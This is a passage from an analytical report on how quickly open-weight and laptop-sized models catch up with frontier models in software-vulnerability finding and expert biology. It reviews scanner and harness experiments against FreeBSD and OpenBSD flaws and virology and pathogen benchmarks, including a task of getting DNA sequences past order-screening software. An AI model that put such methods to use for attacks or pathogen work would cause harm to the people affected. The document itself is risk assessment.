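- He puts open-weight models about four months behind the frontier, in line with Epoch AI's general index. If the 8 to 10 months found on private tests is nearer the truth, his date could slip by about half a year.
- He allows for no improvement in laptops, which he calls conservative. For memory it may be close to realistic, at least at the top of the market, where Apple's limit stayed at 128 gigabytes through three generations of chips.
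- He forecasts equal scores on benchmarks only, and expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months. Counting from the start of 2029, that means the second half of 2029 or early 2030.

Even the benchmark date is about two and a half years after Fable 5, a much longer gap than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. Epoch AI based its figure on the best consumer graphics card and allowed for better cards over the period, while Pateder asked about a laptop like the basic MacBook Air, which costs around $1,000.

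A second forecast falls in between. At the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090, a home graphics card, in roughly 18 months, by late 2027. He too called his estimate conservative. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind closed models on AISI's hacking tests. If Osman's forecast held for hacking, the ability would take about two years to get from closed models to a home graphics card. People who expect rapid spread therefore have good evidence that capabilities reach open-weight models within months, if models of any size count. Their own forecasts for home computers run from about one year to more than three.

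### The argument in biology since 2023

Gopal and colleagues made an early version of this argument about biology in 2023. They warned that publishing the weights of future language models would give many people access to the means of causing a pandemic, however good the safeguards at release, because anyone who downloaded a sufficiently capable model would also get its knowledge.

The practical importance of that warning depended partly on whether a model helps a beginner more than an internet search does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight sets of biology problems. Some novices could use several language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets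 with expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

The study has clear limits. Only 10 people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical training did the programming tasks. Participants knew which group they were in. They did all the work on computers, so the result is not direct evidence about who could succeed in a laboratory. The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help, which suggests that the participants did not use the models' full ability.

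The models that Zhang and colleagues name were closed, so their result concerns how much help models give and leaves open how soon that help spreads. The threshold argument addresses the timing. On Epoch AI's general index, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly above o3, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. If skill in biology follows general ability, downloadable models could have given novices similar help by early 2026.

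There is some evidence of a delay in biology. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss remained behind o3 even after OpenAI trained it to maximize its biology risk, and that o3 was itself below the level OpenAI rates as High. This single comparison shows a gap but not how long it will last.

### What averages over general tests can hide

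All these forecasts rest on general benchmarks, so a skill that spreads slowly might not show up in the average. Epoch AI's four measures consist largely of exam questions and users' opinions of answers, and none separately tests laboratory troubleshooting or a long attack on a network.

A general index can miss the effect of model size, as an example in the Hugging Face article shows. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 47. The larger model scored only one point higher with more than ten times the parameters, yet size made a large difference on Li's test of obscure facts. A forecast based on the index would therefore be too early for any task that depends on such facts.

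Hacking ability also seems to reach open-weight models a little more slowly than general ability does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tests in October 2026, compared with an average of four months on the general index earlier that year. The difference might partly reflect the different dates, and two or three extra months is still far short of a delay of years. These figures cover models of any size, and small models might lag further.

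Supporters of the fast view can answer the objection about averages with a January 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It reports that benchmark scores are well correlated, even across domains, so a model's general score should be a fair guide to its biology and hacking skills. But scores can be highly correlated even if small models lag further behind in one subject. Suppose small models were one year behind the frontier in most subjects and two years behind in biology. Better models would still do better in both, so the correlation would be high, but biology skills would reach home computers a year later than most others.

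## The case that tools and skilled people matter more than the model

Many people who work in computer security think much of hacking skill lies outside the model, whereas the cases for a slow and a fast spread both treat it as something a model has or lacks. A program can give a model one piece of a large job at a time, ask the same question many times and filter the answers. An expert can choose the target and judge the results. On this view, a small model inside a good system may be more dangerous than a large one on its own, so model size is a poor guide to danger.

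The software around a model, which programmers call a harness, determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) says a smaller, cheaper model "requires more scaffolding from the prompter" but finds flaws just as well. Much of the case for the importance of tools and skilled people comes from experiments that the security company AISLE ran in April 2026.

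### AISLE's tests on isolated code

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations and publicised several flaws that the model had found in widely used software. Two of them became test cases for everybody else. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take control of a machine over the network. Its cause is a missing length check, a familiar mistake. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It is much subtler, because a reader of the code has to work out how several comparisons behave when numbers reach the limits of their range.

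Within two days, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. He cut out the function (a self-contained block of code) that held the flaw, added notes on what the code does and where its input comes from, and asked each model for an assessment in a single message, without tools. The models did not have to search for the function. All eight flagged the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and, like Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B, fits on a home graphics card.

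For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort's prompt included a hint about where to look, and he graded the answers from A+ to F. He also checked for false alarms with a short Java program that seems to pass a user's input into a database query but discards it first. After he published, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after its repair. Fort then ran the models on both versions, usually three times each. The table shows five of the open-weight models.

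| Model | Total parameters | Flagged the flawed FreeBSD code | Passed the repaired FreeBSD code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Passed the harmless Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ | no |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ | no |
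| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− | 4 of 4 |

The rankings change from test to test. gpt-oss-120b was the best model on both operating systems but failed the Java exercise, which a model a fifth of its size passed. Fort calls this a "jagged" frontier and concludes that a company's advantage lies in the system it builds and the expertise behind it, since no model is best at everything.

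Small models did worse than that conclusion suggests. Only gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 (which got an A−) did well on the OpenBSD flaw, and both are too large for a home graphics card. The three models that fit on one got a B+, a C and an F, and none worked out the whole flaw. The Java exercise is a single snippet, and Fort thinks large models have almost certainly seen it in training. He describes the results as close to inverse scaling, meaning that smaller models do better, but Gemma 4 31B failed while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every time.

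The most important test is whether models recognize repaired code as safe. Six models flagged the flawed FreeBSD function in 18 of 18 runs, but judged the repaired version safe in only 6 of 18. Three of them called both versions vulnerable every time, so their correct answers on the flawed code are not evidence that they can detect the flaw. The same doubt applies to the eight-out-of-eight result. Fort accepted the point and replied that the system around the model has to catch such errors.

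### Scanning a whole operating system

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner of about 1,700 lines that goes through a codebase one file at a time. A cheap model first writes a short security briefing on the file, then uses the briefing to look for flaws, and then reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds. The model can search the text of the other files but cannot run code.

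Fort first gave the scanner the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file, with and without the flaw. Using gpt-oss-20b, the scanner found the flaw in two of three runs and never reported it in three runs on the repaired file. In the first experiment, the same model had been wrong about the repaired code every time. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the earlier one asked whether the function was safe and the later one counted only reports of this particular flaw. Still, the change is large for a model whose parameters stayed the same. gpt-oss-120b was right in all six runs, and Qwen3 32B found the flaw in only one of three.

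He then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, over the whole kernel (the core) of the FreeBSD operating system, which has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours, and all of the weekend's experiments together cost less than $100. Hundreds of candidate flaws survived the automatic review. Fort's team used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest. Some were real: a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. When Fort ran the other models on the file with that error, gpt-oss-20b found it in all three attempts.

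The scan shows that a weak model can find unknown flaws in important software. It also shows why the people at the end of the process matter. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 1% of files, and the kernel holds 20 flaws it is able to find, of which it catches two-thirds:

false alarms = 35,000 × 0.01 = 350

real findings = 20 × 2/3 ≈ 13

Only about one candidate in 28 would be real, or more than one in four if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%. Someone has to separate the real flaws from the false alarms. Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were real, or how many real flaws were further down the list.

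The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort expects it to miss many of the more complex logical errors as well. He reports no result for the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, on which the models' results had differed in his first test.

### Semgrep's test of the same two flaws

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, published a test with a very different headline ten days after Anthropic's announcement. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested three closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that Semgrep classes as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus). Each model had eight attempts at each task and was told simply to find the vulnerability. The models received either the whole file or only the flawed function.

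Semgrep concluded that no model found either flaw when given the whole file, and that none found them reliably when given only the single function. In its view, models needed a precise description of how a flaw worked to find it reliably, and Fort's prompts had supplied that description.

Its own tables show slightly better results. With the whole OpenBSD file, only one of 40 attempts put the right function first. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 put the right function first in two of eight attempts and explained part of the problem, while Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight, but only after naming a different flaw. Giving the models only the single function made a big difference. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both identified the flaw in all eight attempts and explained part of how it arises. Neither ever got full marks, which required a specific detail about the size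 of the error, but Fort would probably have counted those answers as successes. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave a complete explanation once in eight attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed every time.

The two companies agree more than their headlines suggest. Models often recognise the easier flaw in a short extract, but usually miss both flaws when a plain prompt gives them the whole file. The companies disagree about whether it is fair to give the model the extract. Fort argues that a good harness would produce it anyway, while Semgrep argues that choosing the extract is most of the work of finding a flaw.

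A third company's results favour Fort on this point. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* had the model plan how to divide each file into chunks and started a separate copy on every chunk, so nobody who knew the answer picked the extract. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, compared with none of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split that extreme would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although the companies scored their own runs and may have applied different standards. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in none of its three runs with the same harness, so that wasn't enough for every model. Vidoc Security doesn't report how many false alarms the other chunks produced, and the FreeBSD file alone was divided into 42 chunks.

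All three companies sell security products. AISLE and Vidoc Security benefit if buyers believe a good system can replace a restricted model, and Semgrep benefits if models need software to narrow the search first, which is the approach it recommended. However, AISLE published its full transcripts and Semgrep published its test code, so outsiders can check their work.

### Recognising, finding and exploiting

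Much of the quarrel comes from using one word, "found", for different abilities:

- **Recognising** a flaw means saying what is wrong with a piece of code that somebody has already singled out.
- **Finding** a flaw means locating it in a large codebase without knowing that it exists, and without burying it in false alarms.
- **Exploiting** a flaw means writing a working exploit for it.

Fort's first experiment tested whether models could recognize a flaw when given hints. Semgrep's whole-file test came closer to testing discovery, but the model was still told which file to read and that it contained a flaw. Only the FreeBSD kernel scan tested the full task of finding flaws, and a person reviewed its output. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test in which models must both discover and repair flaws, identifies discovery as the main bottleneck.

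None of the three companies tested exploitation. Fort asked his models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's protections did not apply, and graded all the answers B or better. The models only had to describe an attack, not make one work. None found the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a tight limit on the attack's size, though several suggested others. Fort grants that exploitation may depend more on frontier models. Vidoc Security's *Why Mythos Doesn't Change Much* likewise treats finding a flaw and building an attack as separate abilities, and claims only the first for public models.

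Semgrep points out that a working exploit proves a flaw is real, so a person who can write exploits can sort true findings from false alarms. An attacker with a cheap scanner but without that skill would have several hundred candidate flaws and little idea which to pursue.

### The same model in different harnesses

Later in 2026 several groups measured harness effects more directly, by keeping the model and changing the software. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) looked for one kind of flaw in web applications, a missing check that a user is allowed to see the record they request. It scored models by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall R (the share of real flaws reported):

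F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Semgrep's harness lists every point where the application accepts requests, then directs the model to each one. GPT-5.5 scored three times as high with this harness as with a prompt alone.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran a more careful comparison on a working business codebase whose flaws were not public at the time. They compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that came with a map of how the code's functions connect, and averaged the number of confirmed flaws over two runs. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl, of the consultancy SRLabs, split one long review instruction into separate steps and counted raw findings without checking that each was real.

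| Measure | Model | Plain set-up | Fuller harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on missing access checks (Semgrep) | GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
| Confirmed flaws (Galea Curmi and Wilde) | Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| | GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 42.0 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Unchecked findings (Nohl) | Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 17 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 |

The harness clearly matters, but it is much less clear whether it helps weak models catch up. Galea Curmi and Wilde found the largest proportional gain for the smallest model and none for GPT-5.5, which fits the idea that a strong model already works out for itself what the harness would supply. Nohl found the reverse, with Opus 4.6 nearly doubling its count and Gemma gaining about 40%. GPT-5.5's jump in Semgrep's test also contradicts the idea that frontier models have nothing to gain. But Semgrep was testing its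 own product, on one task and in one run, and its author only assumed which software GPT-5.5 had used in the plain set-up.

Part of the gain comes from the wording of the instructions. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the detailed prompt without the map raised the number of confirmed flaws from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, and from 80.0 to 86.5 for GPT-5.5, a closed one. GLM-5.1 went from finding 38% as many flaws as GPT-5.5 to finding 83% as many, but the share of its reports that were false rose from about 13% to 28%.

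The evidence from ordinary programming is more mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that the older GPT-4o scored from 23% to 39% on software repair tasks depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of linked coding requests, using a minimal harness and three fuller ones. No fuller harness raised any model's score, and in five of the twelve comparisons the score clearly fell. Harnesses may help most when the hard part is knowing where to look, as in a search for flaws, and least when the task already specifies the work.

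### How much the model still matters

The choice of model can make a large difference when the harness stays the same. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports that, given the same scanner's list of suspicious code, one model matched 37 of the 56 known flaws and another matched one. No plausible harness improvement in the table above is that large.

Supporters of the third view tend to treat two claims as one: that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, and that the system matters more than the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison of 24 set-ups strongly supports the first claim but contradicts the second. Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters and fits on a home graphics card, found 96.0 confirmed flaws per scan. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model in a different harness, found 95.0. But Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly larger than Qwen 3.8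 and ran in the same harness, found only 21.0. The gap between Qwen and Gemma came from how their developers had trained them, and the harness could not make up for it.

The exact figures are weakly supported because the test used only one codebase and two runs per set-up. Qwen 3.8's two runs also went through different hosting services. The code was public, so some models may have seen it in training, although the flaws had not been published. The gap between the two small models is still too wide for these problems to explain.

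Harnesses also have limits. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), five models each scanned a difficult codebase five times. Of its 27 known access flaws, 19 were missed by every model in every scan. Semgrep's harness found two of those 19. About half of the misses involved checks spread over a long chain of code, and many of the rest were simple flaws in less familiar places. The models found the missing check where files are downloaded, a textbook example, but overlooked the same mistake elsewhere.

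### Where the skill sits

Some of the expertise in these systems goes into the harness, as prompts that list common mistakes or instructions on how to divide the work. Once written, a harness is as easy to copy as a model's weights, and Fort published his scanner for anyone to use. A new harness can also improve a model that people downloaded months earlier. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a harness that, running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had first reported. The search took a little over two hours and cost $1.39. A lag measured on the day a model's weights come out can therefore shrink without any new model.

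A frontier model sometimes supplies this expertise too. In Nohl's tests, Qwen3.6-35B running on a laptop produced 49 raw findings on a financial application, while Opus 4.6 produced 43 with the same review procedure. But Qwen needed the job cut into small steps with exact file names, and a closed Claude model had written those steps. Qwen might have done much worse if it had planned the review itself. Gemma, the other laptop model, stopped following its instructions when it received the whole job in one prompt.

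*Cochise* (2026), which presents a harness for simulated break-ins, raises the possibility that such gains are temporary. If later models learn to plan and keep track of long jobs themselves, a separate program for this will add little. The model would then matter more relative to the harness, and an attacker would need less outside expertise.

The rest of the skill belongs to the people who choose a target, read the best 30 candidates and recognise the real ones, and nobody can download that skill along with a model. The need for it hinders the least skilled attackers, who have always been the main worry about widely available models, but does little to hinder professional criminals, who already have it. Finding out how far a beginner can get with a model's help would require trials with people, and none of these companies ran one.

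## Does expert biology knowledge grow with a model's size?

Most of the evidence that small models lack rare knowledge comes from questions about places, institutions and computer scientists. Results on biology tests are more mixed. Among very large open-weight models, the bigger ones do better on general laboratory knowledge and on the rarest expert knowledge, but no better on virology. These models all have at least 284 billion parameters, about seven times what a home graphics card can hold, so any conclusion about small models is partly extrapolation.

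### What the biology tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a group that works to prevent pandemics, describes the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The group built it from questions that 68 virologists wrote about their own experience. A typical question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and the group dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. Of more than 500 submitted questions, 322 remained, 221 of them with an image. The group left out general laboratory methods and some material it judged too hazardous.

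For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the fields they had named as their own, and they averaged 22.1%. The scoring explains part of that low figure. In the multiple-response format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, independently of the others, and a question has k statements. The chance of full credit is then:

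score = qᵏ

With five statements per question, a score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 74% of statements correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, which corresponds to 85%, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, which corresponds to 88%. Blind guessing would score about 3%. Requiring all five answers to be correct turns modest differences in judgement into large differences in score, much as a long attack magnifies small differences in reliability per step.

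SecureBio also has three tests without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Both use the all-or-nothing scoring. World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Graders check the model's free-form answers against a list of points to include and errors to avoid. Of the four tests, World Class Biology comes closest to Li's questions about obscure facts, though it also requires reasoning about experiments.

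LAB-Bench and WMDP, two older public tests, are less useful for comparing models of different sizes. Laurent, Janizek and colleagues released LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure skills used in biology research. Its section on laboratory protocols, ProtocolQA, is close to saturation even in a version with open-ended answers, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers have used it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a lower score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

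Multiple-choice tests like these are imperfect measures of knowledge, since a model that knows nothing would get about a quarter of WMDP's four-option questions right by guessing. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) rotated the order of the options and found that the one closed model it tested gave unstable answers. It could not rule out errors in the answer keys, or that the questions had appeared in the model's training data. The format probably also overstates what small models know, as it may have done on the medical questions, so a small model that nearly matched a large one on WMDP might still know much less.

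### Frontier scores on the virology test

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert on the virology test. Later models scored well above the median expert.

| Model | Score on the full test | Percentile among expert virologists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 94th |
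| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100th |

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The model outperformed every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still put frontier scores at around 52%, with considerable room left before saturation. The real room for improvement may be smaller than the remaining 48 points, because SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and the key may sometimes be wrong.

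Models beat individual specialists on questions that specialists wrote. SecureBio suggests this is because the answer key records what several virologists agree on, and models have absorbed this agreement from scattered remarks in papers, online forums and patents. If so, the training text contains some of the know-how that seems unwritten. Small models are worst at retaining facts that are rarely repeated, so performance on virology troubleshooting should depend strongly on model size.

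OpenAI's more recent tests go beyond knowledge questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of several new ones. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project, equivalent to several weeks' work, GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. OpenAI also had two leading experts in pandemic science probe a version of the model without refusals for ideas about new threats, and they reported that it struggled to combine known concepts in creative ways. Knowledge scores don't measure that ability, and a model with more stored facts would not necessarily be better at it.

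### Scores by parameter count

The virology series can't be plotted against size because the companies that built those models keep their parameter counts private. Open-weight models allow the comparison. The AI company Reflection AI published one such model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. To assess Beam's risks, the company ran SecureBio's four tests on it and 12 other open-weight models, three times each and without tools (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

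The table compares Beam with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested itself. SecureBio describes the expert figures for the first three tests as above the experts' average or median.

| Test | Questions | Human experts | Beam | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| World Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 53.2% |
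| Human Pathogen | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Virology, text only | 107 | 21% | 52.0% | 50.5% | not comparable |

Beam's 52.0% on virology matches GPT-5.5's score, but the two models took different versions of the test. Reflection AI tested Beam on only the text questions from a July 2026 revision, leaving out the 172 that need an image, while GPT-5.5 answered the original 322 questions, including those with images. For the same reason, GLM-5.2's 56.4% on the revised text questions, the highest score of the 13 models, doesn't show that it outperforms GPT-5.5.

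Kimi K3 has 5.6 times as many parameters as Beam, so at Li's rate of 16 points per tenfold increase, it should score about 12 points higher. It scored 11 points higher on molecular biology and 10 higher on World Class Biology, which both roughly fit. On the pathogen and virology tests, Kimi K3 was behind by only one or two questions, too few to count as a difference. The 10-point gap on World Class Biology is also only about ten questions, and because the test groups its questions into 46 shared scenarios, one unfamiliar topic can make a model miss several at once.

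The models scored on molecular biology span the widest range of sizes. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 47.7%, Beam 48.5%, Inkling 1T (about a trillion parameters, judging by its name) 51.8% and Kimi K3 59.3%. Kimi K3 is almost exactly ten times the size of V4 Flash and scored about 12 points higher. Most of that increase comes from Kimi K3 alone, and without it the slope would be 7 or 8 points per tenfold increase in size. Extending the trend down to 28 billion parameters, with or without Kimi K3, gives a score of 36% to 40%, still above the expert mark of 33%.

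That estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates from four models, each from a different developer, to a size far outside their range. The drop could be much steeper, or it could be shallower if a developer of a small model concentrated on biology.

The flat virology scores are harder to explain, but refusals may be one reason. On the molecular biology, virology and pathogen tests, Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers and did not record how many there were. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. If Kimi K3 refused even a few questions, its scores understate what it knows.

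Training text is another possible explanation. Reflection AI filtered and prepared scientific documents separately and gave Beam extra training on science and niche subjects, which could make up for its smaller size. Storage may also not be the limit for models this large. At 2 bits per parameter, Beam could hold about a trillion bits, some 70 times what Allen-Zhu and Li estimated for English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. Whether a model of this size knows virology would then depend on how much virology text it was trained on. A 20-billion-parameter model could hold only about three times the Wikipedia and textbook estimate and needs part of that space for everything else, so size could still matter a great deal for small models.

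Beam uses only 23 billion parameters at a time, but its weights would need about 270 gigabytes of memory, more than eight RTX 5090 cards hold. The comparison also can't separate the effect of total parameters from that of active parameters, because Kimi K3 exceeds Beam by similar factors on both, 5.6 for total and 4.4 for active.

A cleaner comparison would keep the developer and training text the same and change only the size, for example with two Qwen, Gemma or Llama models or the two gpt-oss models. Reflection AI tested gpt-oss-120b but not gpt-oss-20b. The closest comparisons within a model family are on related subjects. Size made little difference between two Qwen models on multiple-choice medical questions, but a large difference between the two gpt-oss models on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts. The effect of size on expert biology is probably somewhere in between, smaller for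 standard methods and larger for what only a few specialists know.

Model size predicted little about performance on tasks that required several steps and the use of software. In one, run by Reflection AI, a model plans how to build a DNA sequence from fragments. GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded every time, and Beam 82% of the time, but 11 of the 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once in three attempts. A harder task tested whether a model could get a sequence past the software that screens DNA orders. Kimi K3 led with an average score of 46%, against 28% for Beam. When only the best of three attempts at each sequence was counted, Beam averaged 52% and ranked fifth. Scoring models by their best attempt instead of their average changes the ranking here too, and with only ten sequences per task, none of these rankings is secure.

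### How far open-weight models trail in biology

Open-weight models seem to lag closed models only briefly on the molecular biology test. Kimi K3 scored three points higher than GPT-5.5, and its weights came out on 27 July 2026, less than four months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of those it was asked.

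Rare expert knowledge took longer to reach open-weight models. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 56.2% on the World Class Biology questions it was willing to answer. Kimi K3, whose weights came out more than seven months later, scored 47.9% on the same 96 questions. Unless another open-weight model reached GPT-5.2's level first, the lag at that level is more than seven months. By contrast, Raschka put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind on general ability.

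Two problems weaken this comparison. First, GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as wrong would lower its score to about 47%, level with Kimi K3. Excluding refusals gives a better measure of what a model knows, but only if the refused questions were no harder than the rest. Second, the graders differed. Reflection AI used a jury of three open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, a relative of Kimi K3. The longer lag on rare knowledge is plausible, but a change of grading method could shrink it considerably.

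SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

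The estimate of "a few months" is consistent with the molecular biology scores and with the general lag of about four months. It is too vague to show whether biology spreads more slowly than other skills, because it could mean three months or seven. Refusals could also distort the estimate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. If a closed model also refused biology tasks and got no credit for them, the knowledge gap would look smaller than it is. GLM-5.2 may also be unusually strong in virology, where it outscored Kimi K3 by six points on the text-only questions.

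### Near-parity on graduate science questions

The lag seems to have disappeared on some science tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and several closed models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a difference of three questions, which is well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 scored half a percentage point higher than Claude Opus 4.8.

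Mythos Preview clearly outscored GLM-5.2 on other tests. On the olympiad problems of FrontierScience, which also covers the three sciences, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

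A test can hide a gap in this way if most of its questions require only knowledge that every strong model has. Suppose every strong model can answer 90% of the questions, and the other 10% need rare knowledge. A strong model with 30% of the rare knowledge scores 93%, and one with 60% scores 96%. The second model has twice as much of the rare knowledge, but its score is only three points higher.

The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by five points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (90.4% against 95.5%) and by 15 points on the rarer biology of World Class Biology (38.2% against 53.2%). The wider gap is weaker evidence of a larger lag in rare biology than it appears, because point gaps can understate differences near the top of a scale. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro made about 19 errors, twice as many as GPT-5.5's 9 or so.

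Odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, allow a fairer comparison than percentages, and CAISI uses a scale based on them to combine its tests. GPT-5.5's odds were about 2.2 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on GPQA Diamond, which covers general science, and about 1.8 times on World Class Biology, which covers rare biology. Saturated tests, where scores are near the maximum, make open-weight models look closer than they are, particularly to readers who compare percentages. But these two models give no sign that the hidden gap is larger in biology than in general science.

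The only dedicated biology test in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 measures whether a model complies with sensitive requests and how much detail it gives. It doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so the assessment can't show how much specialist biology GLM-5.2 knows.

### What search tools change

A search tool should narrow the gap between small and large models most when a single document contains the answer, as with many textbook facts. Search should help less on the virology test, because SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching. It might still help a small model, which may know technical terms that a non-expert lacks and can read many more pages. World Class Biology requires a model to combine findings from several disciplines, so a small model would have to find the right papers and then reason about them correctly. Large models can search too,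 and may gain as much. Reflection AI's scores on the knowledge tests come from models without tools, so they probably overstate how far behind a small model with access to a good library would be, especially on the rare facts where size seems to matter most.

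## Can further training supply what a smaller or open model lacks?

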